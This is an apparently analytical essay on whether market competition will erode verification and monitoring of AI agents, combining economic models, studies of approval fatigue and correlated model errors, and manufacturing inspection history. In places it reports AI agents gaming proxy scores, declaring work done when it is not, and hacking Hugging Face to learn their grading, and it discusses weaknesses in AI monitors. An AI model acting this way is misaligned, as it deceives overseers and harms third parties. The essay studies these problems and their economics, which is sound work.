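The claim that verification depends on human time is already doubtful for some checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI verification, and in their model its cost falls towards zero as computing grows. They consider it an illusion of safety because a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots, and they assume a large penalty on alignment to represent this. The penalty should be small for a test suite that runs the code, but could be large for a second copy of the same model judging whether the first understood a tax rule.

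Better-aligned agents also need fewer checks, as the payroll figures showed. According to the paper, this improvement probably won't last without human effort. In its model, alignment decays when agents take on work that people cannot verify. If the pressure towards decay equals the human effort to maintain alignment, alignment settles at one half, and with no effort it falls to zero. But the rate of decay is also an assumption, and a developer may replace an agent's AI model with a better-aligned one before any decay matters.

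The assumption that losses fall on others matters most. Suppose verification becomes 20 times cheaper, so that the payroll company pays $500 for what used to cost $10,000. If each failure still costs it $250, it spends about $2,300 a month on verification and lets through only two failures. It would stop buying verification only if its loss per failure fell to $2.50, whereas at the old price it would have stopped at $50. But if it loses nothing from failures, it has no financial reason to pay for even the cheapest check. A firm that bears heavy losses will pay even for slow and expensive experts. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect this in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are costly or regulators demand a high standard.

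Their model therefore predicts that checks will disappear in some markets and survive in others. Most deployers bear some of the losses from failures, and estimating how much requires evidence about who has paid for recent ones. The prediction that checks will disappear is most convincing where harm appears late and falls on strangers, as when an agent leaves a security hole in software that other companies use. It is least convincing where a botched task immediately harms the company that ran the agent.

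## The view that firms will keep the checks because failures cost more

Some people expect firms to keep their checks because of what mistakes cost them. When an agent botches a task for the company that runs it, the company has to find the mistake, undo it and redo the work. If a check catches expensive mistakes, dropping it raises the firm's costs, so price competition gives the firm more reason to keep it.

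Philip Crosby, who ran quality control at the conglomerate ITT, made the boldest version of this argument to manufacturers in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He argued that doing a job properly the first time costs less than scrapping, repairing and replacing bad products, so quality is free in the sense that a firm gets back more than it spends. Crosby thought firms should aim for zero defects, whereas Juran's optimum allows some.

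Crosby's argument supports spending on quality more than it supports spending on checks. He wanted firms to prevent defects, and regarded inspection as an expensive way to find them too late. A payroll company that followed his advice would look for a better-trained agent and hope to check it less. Checking less would not be erosion if failures fell as fast as the checking did. But a deployer usually can't retrain the model it rents, so much of the quality it can buy comes from checks.

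### Control as part of the product

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic government action or technical breakthroughs, and they expect controlling it to take up a growing share of people's jobs. They argue that firms have a commercial reason to pay for this work, because in many uses a poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense.

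During a test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that known control methods would have prevented the attack. They admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks that arise before deployment. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

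The attack does not directly test their original argument, because no customer was waiting for the agents' work and so their misbehaviour did not spoil a sale. But OpenAI had a reputation to lose and still did not take precautions that were already available, which suggests that firms can misjudge these risks even when failure would be embarrassing. However, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce despite the fairly small harm. If that continues, failures will cost developers more than the direct damage.

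By November the emphasis had moved further from firms' own incentives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out four theses for a new research organisation, STABL. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks, want society to become more resilient, and think that existing institutions need serious reform. None of the four theses is that firms will keep agents under control out of self-interest.

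### Selling verified work

Another argument is that when agents make raw output cheap, sellers can't charge much for producing it but may be able to charge for assurance that it is right. Even Catalini and colleagues, who expect many firms to skip verification, think profits will move towards firms that can stand behind their results.

Suppose a client of the payroll company would need ten minutes of an employee's time, worth $5, to check each corrected record. An unchecked correction priced at $1.50 would then cost that client $6.50 in total. If the company's own $0.30 check is good enough to replace the client's, the company could charge $3 for a checked correction and still save the client $3.50.

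This works only if the client would otherwise have checked the record on its own. A client that never checks sees two similar services, one of which costs more. The client also has to believe that the company does the checking, a problem Klein and Leffler's price premium is meant to solve.

### How prices could discipline an agent

The argument so far has been about what firms and customers want. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a market force that acts on the agent itself. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

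In the model, many small, identical firms produce goods using workers and AI. Each firm gives its agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts some of it, a, into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score. This score measures apparent success that the owner would not pay for, such as passing tests with code that does not do what the firm needs. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the split that maximises

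m × (profit from useful work) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly further gaming loses its appeal. The firm expects to keep a share m of profit, where m is 1 if nothing threatens the whole economy.

The agent diverts capacity until the profit lost from diverting one more unit equals the gain in its score. If every agent diverts more, useful AI work becomes scarce. Workers have less of it to work with, so firms want fewer workers, and wages fall until firms are willing to employ everyone again. Each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit because it is scarcer and because the labour that goes with it is cheaper. In Pinter's illustrative example, diverting half of all capacity would raise the value of another unit of useful work by 59% at the old wage, and by 74% once wages had fallen by 13%. This increase in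 value gives the agents a stronger reason to do useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

Higher profits from useful work can influence an agent only if it values its firm's profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might do so because revenue pays for its computing. But if training has taught an agent to care only about passing tests, those profits will not change what it does.

### How two equilibria arise

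Diversion can also harm firms other than the agent's own, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Pinter represents this as a common loss, which leaves everyone with only a fraction ρ of their income. It happens with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion across the economy and ξ measures how quickly the risk rises with it. A firm therefore expects to keep a share m = 1 − q + ρq of its profit.

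The common loss reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's score, since the agent has already passed its test. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent, while gaming is worth as much as before. Agents therefore shift further from useful work to gaming, which makes the loss even more likely. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the score in the same proportion as the profit.

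Price discipline and the feedback from common risk push in opposite directions, and which one wins can depend on what agents expect from each other. In Pinter's illustration, a common loss destroys 99% of output. There are three levels of diversion at which agents that expect that level also choose it. Pinter's equations give these outcomes:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Share of profit a firm expects to keep | Output before any loss, relative to no diversion |
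|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

Only the lowest level, 3%, and the highest, 87%, are stable. If agents expect each other to divert 20% of capacity to gaming, another unit of useful work is worth 0.089 to an agent and another unit of gaming 0.077, so agents reduce gaming until they reach 3%. If they expect 50%, the values are 0.032 for useful work and 0.038 for gaming, so they increase gaming until they reach 87%. The 35% level is the tipping point. Two economies with the same technology and agents could therefore end up with very different levels of gaming, although Pinter does not model how expectations would change in practice.

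Even the better outcome leaves a 14% chance of losing almost everything. Price discipline can keep diversion to a few per cent of capacity and still leave far too much risk if a small amount is dangerous.

The illustration uses extreme figures, and Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert. To get plausible values, Pinter asked four language models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, for three assessments each of an imagined British economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The models estimated how strongly agents would value the proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss. Their central estimates imply a single equilibrium, with agents diverting between 1% and 7% of capacity and a common-loss probability between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from common risk adds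 at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These numbers are the opinions of language models and are weak evidence about real firms. Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an input to the exercise. Some models described diversion as gaming tests inside a firm, while others described it as actions that affected shared systems. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges one response gave, though no model proposed that combination.

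### How much verification owners buy

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that does not work. More verification lowers ψ, the weight the agent puts on the proxy score, and each further step costs more than the last. Verification here gives the agent less reason to produce defects, whereas inspection in Deming's rule finds defects that already exist.

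Owners buy some verification even without regulation, because an agent that games less does more useful work and earns them more profit. Pinter finds that they do not necessarily buy too little, even though each owner ignores the benefit to everyone else of a lower shared risk.

If there were no common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and a small cut by all of them together would make people better off. This is because each owner works out the return on verification at the current wage. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for workers and wages rise. Workers gain what owners pay, so the higher wage is not itself a loss to society. But it makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents shift back towards gaming, and owners get less useful work for their money than they expected.

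A common risk gives verification two benefits that owners ignore. Verification makes the loss less likely, and agents then expect firms to keep more of their profit, which gives agents more reason to do useful work. These benefits may or may not outweigh the wage effect. In one of Pinter's examples, a common loss has a probability of about 4% and halves everyone's income. Under Pinter's formulas, the two benefits are then about four times as large as the wage effect, so owners buy too little verification. Owners would buy too much if diversion raised the risk only about a fifth as much.

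Shifting a little spending from computing capacity to verification raises welfare more than increasing verification alone, because it avoids the wage effect. An owner who has chosen both amounts to maximise profit gets the same return on the last dollar spent on each. If every firm installs slightly less capacity and spends the savings on hidden tests, the cut in capacity reduces useful work and the tests increase it. For a small change these effects cancel, so useful work, output and wages stay the same, and the capacity used for gaming falls by the full amount of the cut. Less gaming lowers the common risk, which encourages a little more useful work. In the same example, the shift raises welfare about twice as much as the same increase in verification alone.

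The result requires some common risk, and it holds only below the tipping point at which feedback from that risk runs away. Pinter also warns that a subsidy for verification would generally change firms' choices differently and would need its own analysis. Still, if firms responded to a price war by spending a little less on verification and using the money to run more agents, they would be making Pinter's shift in reverse, and the result implies that people would be worse off.

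### Losses the firm does not feel

The obvious objection to this view is that a firm's self-interest protects it only against losses it bears, and Pinter's model largely supports this objection. Each owner knows that a common loss would cut its income. But one small firm can hardly change the risk of one, so the owner takes that risk as given, and it gives the owner no reason to verify more. For the same reason, firms in the basic model install too much AI. In one example, they install 1 unit of capacity, when about 0.86 would be best for society.

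A provider that ran agents for many firms would bear more of the common loss. Pinter considers an AI controller that directs the agents of a whole group of firms. The controller accounts for the risk to all its clients, which discourages diversion, but it also accounts for how diversion holds down the wages they pay, which encourages diversion. Fewer, larger providers could therefore increase or reduce diversion.

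The model also assumes that diverted capacity earns the firm no revenue. It does earn revenue when customers pay for what Catalini and colleagues call counterfeit utility, and the firm then loses much less by leaving the gaming unchecked.

The model also doesn't show what happens when competition becomes fiercer, because its firms are already too small to influence prices. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a different model, of the race to build artificial general intelligence, in which the number of competitors can vary. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, because being first carries an enormous reward. A company that runs payroll agents gets no such reward for being first, so this result is more relevant to developers than to most deployers.

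Even within one company, then, some checks are safer from cuts than others. The payroll company has good reason to test whether its agent calculates overtime correctly, but much less reason to pay for a monitor that detects the agent probing another company's servers, unless it expects to be blamed for the probing. If it had to save money, it would probably cut the monitor first, and its clients would see no change in their payroll.

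## The view that checks will remain but check less

A client can't see the payroll company's monitor, but it can ask whether the company has one. If clients ask, the company has a reason to keep the monitor running, but much less reason to keep it working well. On this view, firms will keep the checks that buyers and regulators ask about and spend less on what outsiders can't see: how many tasks a monitor covers, how many failures it catches, and whether anyone follows up on its alerts.

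The effects of such savings multiply. Suppose the company's agent makes two harmful mistakes per 1,000 tasks, as before. The monitor covers every task and catches 70% of the mistakes, and staff follow up every alert, so the company stops 1.4 mistakes per 1,000 tasks. If it then monitors only half of the tasks, switches to a cheaper model that catches half of the mistakes in them, and follows up 60% of the alerts, it stops only 0.3. The company can still truthfully tell clients that it monitors its agent and that staff review alerts.

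Bug-finding tools show how much a firm could save by checking less. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search old versions of 20 software projects for bugs, and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 17.3% of these bugs at the highest reasoning effort, at a cost of $131, and 5.3% at the lowest, at a cost of $8. About 7% of its reports matched a later fix at either setting. A customer reading the cheaper reports would therefore see findings of similar quality, and would not know how many bugs the model had missed.

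### Meeting the visible requirement

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain why a firm might behave this way. In their model, a developer first chooses two things. Auditability is how easily outsiders can examine its system, for example through documentation and access for testing. Mitigation is work that makes harm less likely. The deployer buys the system only if its auditability reaches a floor, such as a procurement standard, and then chooses how much to monitor it. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the developer only if there is evidence. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of evidence is

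1 − exp(−auditability − monitoring)

The developer meets the visible requirement exactly, because exceeding it would cost money, win no extra business and make a penalty more likely. It decides how much to mitigate by weighing the cost against the penalties avoided. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance when the developer meets the requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society.

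The deployer monitors because evidence helps it recover some of its losses. Switching costs make that harder. A payroll company that has built its prompts and software around one model can't credibly threaten to leave, so evidence is less useful to it and it monitors less. The developer then has less to fear from penalties and does less to mitigate risks.

In the example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring without mitigation, and eliminating it is best for society. The auditability floor stays at 0.2.

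| Setting | Switching cost | Strength of independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and an audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

When lock-in is high, a deployer with evidence can recover at most a tenth of its loss. Easier switching raises that limit to half, so the deployer monitors more than three times as much and expected harm falls by 27%. Auditability is the same in both settings, so a buyer who looked only at that would see no difference.

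In the last setting, an independent audit exposes the developer to penalties whether or not the deployer monitors. The developer would mitigate by up to 1.18 but stops at 0.6, because that is enough to eliminate the harm. The deployer then has nothing left to find and stops monitoring. This is not erosion, because the risk has disappeared too. But the deployer can safely stop only because it can observe mitigation directly in the model. A real deployer would have to keep some monitoring to know that the system was still safe.

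A weaker audit gives a similar but less extreme result. With high lock-in and an audit strength of 0.2, the model's equations give monitoring of 0.016 and expected harm of 0.19, both about half their levels in the first row. Harm can therefore rise or fall when monitoring falls, depending on what caused the fall in monitoring.

Burnat and Davidson's model can't show that price competition causes proxy compliance, because it has a single developer, no repeated dealings and no reputation, and they describe its numbers as illustrative. If anything, it suggests that rivals would help if they made switching easier, because the deployer could then insist on less harm. That depends on the deployer suffering from the harm, since customers may switch to a more lenient checker when other people suffer instead.

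### Inspectors who want repeat business

A driver who takes a car for an emissions test wants it to pass, and most of the pollution harms other people. In New York State, private garages carry out these tests. The state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. But most of them also do repairs, and an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

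In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. About 7% of cars failed, so for each extra rival, slightly more than one in 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

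Areas with many garages might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked at cases where competition should matter less. Some 442 facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had no significant effect on luxury cars, whose owners shop around less. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose results are easier to manipulate. New garages, which had few loyal customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Competition is the most natural explanation for this pattern, although Bennett and colleagues say they can't interpret their results as definitively causal.

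Competition from nearby rivals had a small effect overall, accounting for at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, compared with about two million failures. The programme still had value, but competition made it more lenient even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 alone. Every car that wrongly passed also had a valid record of inspection.

Evidence from Chile supports the same conclusion. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found that vehicle inspectors began misreporting as soon as they faced competition. Giving each market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and produced lasting cuts in emissions without worsening service.

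Both studies suggest that inspectors are more lenient when the people they inspect can take their business elsewhere. To reduce this leniency, an experiment in Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. The same concern applies to only some checks on agents. The payroll company wants a code reviewer to find mistakes in its overtime calculations, so it has no reason to look for a lenient one. If it needs a certificate to convince clients that its agent is secure, it is more like the driver and has reason to prefer a lenient inspector.

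### Approvals without attention

Human approval looks convincing in a policy document because a company can show that a person agreed to every risky command. But people's review of those commands can easily become less careful. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The 97% acceptance rate in Claude Code covers only the prompts that users see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

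Even careful developers approve some agent actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but knowing the danger was not enough to make them careful. The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the figures may not represent developers in general.

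Competition can weaken checks through deadlines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. The approval prompts also contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without making its effects clear.

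Fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A developer who steps in five times at the right moments may do more good than one who clicks through 100 prompts, even though the second developer would appear more diligent on record.

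### Checkers with the same blind spots

A company can avoid approval fatigue by having another model do the checking. But Catalini and colleagues warn that this model may share the agent's blind spots, and it may also share those of the other checkers. If two checkers each miss 30% of mistakes, both will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they always miss the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code written by a model from its own family comes close to missing all the same mistakes, especially without a specification to compare the code against.

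Models from different companies also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

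A correlation that high would more than halve the value of the payroll company's second check, from the earlier estimate of about $0.11 a task to less than $0.05. Two checks that each catch 70% of mistakes would together catch 91% if they were independent, but only 79% with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation for payroll mistakes may differ from the one for comparisons of written answers, but a client who heard only that the company had two checks would have no way to know what it was.

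Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

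A model can also rate its own work too favorably. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code and actions, either in the conversation where the model had just produced them or in a fresh one. In one setting, a model reviewing its own code in the same conversation was five times more likely to approve a change that followed a prompt injection. Starting a fresh conversation is a cheap remedy. But developers often test monitors on fixed examples from other sources, where the bias is weak or absent, so a firm could honestly report a good test score for a monitor that performs much worse in use.

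A reviewer's activity is an equally poor guide to how well it checks. In the tests in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), agents reviewing code opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so a log of opened files would not have revealed most of the failures. The agents rarely ran the code and sometimes accepted the author's description of what it did.

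In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents usually reported a request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. Models asked whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. On average, agents completed 51% of the series, and 59% when an outside test showed that a request had failed and they had one chance to repair it. The outside test helped because it was not based on the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

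Using a different model for the second review may provide some of this benefit. In a small experiment, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a leading model from another company raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

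### When results expose a hollow check

The main reply to this view is that a check that catches less lets failures through, and failures leave evidence. Emissions testing supports this up to a point. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly, so the test results were enough to raise suspicion without anyone measuring pollution on the road.

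Researchers could do this because state governments collected results from many garages in the same format. But agents' records are scattered among several companies, as Srikumar and Nguyen noted.

Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those where a classifier checked the actions instead. Users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

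How soon such data arrive depends on the failure. Employees notice missing overtime on their next payslip, so the payroll company could count the mistakes that got through. If its monitor's detection rate fell from 70% to 40%, it would expect 16 such mistakes in about 13,000 tasks instead of eight, and that increase would usually be large enough to notice. Counting missed security holes might take years, and the count would still be incomplete. Even the 18 months of fixes that Paina and colleagues collected covered only some of the bugs present at the start.

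A firm can test its checks without waiting for real failures by planting known errors and counting how many the checks catch, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, or the result will overstate how well the checks work. Unless a contract or a regulator requires the firm to share the result, it may tell clients only when the result is good.

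## Whether financial pressure makes manufacturers inspect less

Companies have used AI agents for only a few years, but manufacturers have decades of records of what they spent on quality and what their failures cost. An ideal study would track many firms' inspection budgets and failures through a price war. The closest studies measure either inspection spending or financial pressure, but not both. Those that measure financial pressure also measure failures.

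### Plants that reduced defects without inspecting more

A plant can safely spend less on inspection if it makes fewer defects. Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, examined the quality costs that 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies reported over time. Most of the units kept lowering their failure costs while their prevention and appraisal costs stayed level or fell. Ittner considers this consistent with learning, in which staff at a plant with an effective quality programme keep finding and removing causes of defects, so failure costs keep falling with little or no extra spending.

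*Is quality still free?* (Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann, 2016) compared costs at different levels of quality. Where quality was higher, failure costs and total quality costs were significantly lower, but spending on prevention and appraisal was not significantly higher. That result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Juran's curve, in which each improvement in quality requires more spending on prevention and appraisal.

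*Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*, a conference paper by Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann, has more detail on changes over time. It uses 204 survey responses from plants of German, Austrian and Swiss companies that make machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles. Each response gave costs for the latest year and for three years earlier.

| Cost | Average share of sales in the latest year | Average change over three years, in percentage points |
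|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.5% | About 0 |
| Appraisal | 0.9% | −0.06 |
| Internal failure | 0.6% | −0.22 |
| External failure | 0.6% | −0.12 |
| Total | 2.6% | −0.40 |

Defect rates fell by a median of about 40% among the responses that included them for both years. Most of the saving came from fewer failures. Relative to sales, internal failure costs fell by about a quarter and external failure costs by about a sixth, but appraisal costs fell by only about 6%.

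The plants were spending more on inspection in absolute terms. Their sales grew by an average of 46% over the three years, and the paper's regression implies that appraisal spending grew by about 42%. They were spreading inspection costs over more sales rather than dismissing inspectors to survive a price war. *Long-run dynamics between cost of quality and quality performance* (Sturm, Kaiser and Hartmann, 2019) also reports that quality costs grow more slowly than sales, but it probably uses the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

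How safely a plant can cut inspection also depends on its existing quality. Carr and Ponemon (1994), in *The behavior of quality costs*, studied 47 pulp and paper mills over four years. Spending on prevention and appraisal had a strong effect on external failure costs (those from defects that reach customers) at mills with poor quality and a weaker effect where quality was high. This spending had no significant association with internal failure costs (those from defects caught before shipping), possibly because inspectors stopped bad paper from reaching customers but the mills kept making just as much of it.

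All this evidence comes from firms that may be unusually good at quality. Plewa and colleagues used a survey that recruited people through announcements in a professional magazine and offered them a report comparing their plant with others. A manager whose plant was getting worse had less reason to reply. The plants reported their own costs, and Plewa and colleagues say they can establish only correlations. Ittner's explanation applies to companies with an effective quality programme, and a company that cuts inspection because it is short of money may not have one.

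Some of the fall in internal failure costs could also not be real. A plant that inspects less, like the company Deming knew that eliminated eight of its ten inspectors, records fewer defects. The fall in external failure costs is more reassuring, because customers can return defective goods whether or not anyone inspected them. But some defects take longer than three years to appear, and unhappy customers don't always complain.

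### Firms that are short of money

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt or a higher likelihood of financial distress were more likely to recall a product. These firms' recalls were also more frequent and more severe.

Debt might not be the cause, since a badly managed firm could both borrow too much and make unsafe products. Kini and colleagues therefore used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. No single firm's quality problems caused these events, so they help separate the effect of lacking money from the effect of bad management. The researchers also found that firms with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis, when credit was scarce, had more recalls. A firm usually agrees the date of a long-term repayment years in advance, so the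 date is unlikely to reflect the quality of its current products.

This is good evidence that a lack of money leads to more product failures, but it doesn't show what the firms cut. A firm that needed cash could have dismissed inspectors, bought cheaper parts, postponed maintenance or shortened training. Recalls also measure failures imperfectly, because somebody has to discover the fault and decide to act on it. If firms in distress put off expensive recalls, the true effect is larger than the measured one.

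Debt and price competition are different kinds of pressure. A price war lowers every seller's profits, but only a seller short of cash has to drop a check that would pay for itself later. If AI firms behave the same way, price competition will probably erode monitoring and verification first among deployers and resellers with little cash, rather than across the whole market.

Airlines show a similar pattern. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that an airline's quality, measured by mishandled baggage and punctuality, fell when it was in financial distress but rose in bankruptcy. They treat quality as a choice between cash now and revenue later, and an airline close to collapse has reason to choose the cash. In bankruptcy, a US airline can reject leases and renegotiate labour contracts, which may give it room to win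 passengers back. The urgent need for cash may therefore harm quality more than the losses themselves do.

The evidence on airlines is mixed. Other research, covering 1998 to 2006, found that US carriers in greater financial distress were more punctual and lost fewer bags. But passengers notice a lost bag the same day, and neither measure would show whether an airline was spending less on checking its wings for cracks.

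### When a failure stops production

Competition can also give a firm more reason to be careful. From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved. Some policymakers had worried that the new owners would neglect it.

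In an article summarising the research, Hausman (2014) reports that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The improvement did not come from running the reactors less, since Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

Hausman's explanation is that a safety incident can shut a plant for a long time. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a large profit every day it is shut, while a utility whose regulated prices cover its costs loses less. In the earlier formula for when a check pays for itself, selling the reactors raised b, the share of the loss that falls on the firm.

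Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller and less statistically significant improvement, which was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Competition may not have made the reactors safer, but neither analysis found that it made them more dangerous.

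Hausman warns against relying on competition alone. Owners don't have enough reason of their own to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can directly measure the risk and their liability is limited. The result also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. It might not hold for a plant about to close, because the owner would have little future profit to protect.

By the same logic, a deployer has good reason to keep a check that prevents failures that would stop the work, such as the payroll company's agent taking the system offline on payday. But many checks also interrupt the work, as when a classifier blocks a harmless command. A deployer can therefore often get more work out of an agent by removing a check, at least until something goes wrong, whereas at a nuclear plant avoiding incidents and producing more electricity mostly go together.

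### Boeing's plan to replace inspection with prevention

The aircraft maker Boeing once tried to follow Crosby's advice to prevent defects rather than inspect for them. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019), the company told its machinists' union in December 2018 that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks as no longer necessary. It planned to cut about 450 inspector jobs in 2019 and perhaps as many in 2020, out of just over 3,000 in the Seattle area. It was increasing production at the time and said it would move the inspectors to other work.

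Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, had worked for Toyota and took car manufacturing as his model. Boeing planned to redesign parts to make them easier to fit, simplify the order of assembly and give mechanics better tools. One new device measured the gaps where a 787's wing joins its body and sent the measurements to the workshop that made spacers to fill those gaps. Boeing considered the device so accurate that the job no longer needed a quality inspection. The company would check one part in every 100 or 1,000 instead of every part.

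Boeing also wanted to work faster. According to its talking points for managers, which The Seattle Times obtained, mechanics who verified their own work would not have to wait for an inspector.

Gonzalez-Beltran said inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects, which he meant as a reason to rely on them less. But if a factory makes 100 defects and inspectors catch 87, only 13 get through. To do as well through prevention alone, the factory would have to make 87% fewer defects. Boeing's data showed a 20% fall in defects per plane between 2017 and 2018. With a fall of that size and no inspection, 80 defects would get through, about six times as many as with inspection.

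This comparison is harsh on Boeing. The company said it would remove checks only from stable processes with few defects, would always inspect critical safety work, and had further checks later on the assembly line. But for any single check, prevention makes up for its removal only if it reduces defects by at least the share that the check was catching.

The union suspected that even the 20% fall was not real. An inspector quoted in Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* said the figures had improved "only because the defects aren't being identified". Several inspectors said managers had pressed them to have faulty parts fixed without recording the defects. Investigators from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had confirmed a whistleblower's complaint about unrecorded repairs at one Boeing site. Gonzalez-Beltran called these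 isolated cases.

To find out when sampling was not enough, Boeing had auditors watch mechanics do a small, random selection of jobs. In the last three months of 2018, auditors watched 1,200 of about 60,000 jobs on the 747, 767 and 777 that involved grounding electrical components, which protects the plane from lightning. Mechanics did 93% of the watched jobs properly, short of the required 95%, so Boeing had to go back to inspecting all jobs of this kind until ten planes in a row met the standard.

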